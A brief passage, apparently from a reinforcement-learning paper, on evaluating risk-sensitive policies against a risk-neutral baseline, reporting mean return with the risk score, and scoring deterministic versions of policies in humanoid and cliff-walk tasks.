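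The last comparison is with a risk-neutral policy, trained with the same number of episodes and starting points and scored on the same risk objective. The humanoid results show why its mean return should be reported alongside the risk score. If the risk-trained policy gains almost as much on the mean as on the risk objective, better optimisation probably explains the gain. It also helps to score a deterministic version of each policy that always takes the most probable action, since a convex $g$ never requires randomness. In the cliff walk, a policy that follows the short path would then never fall.
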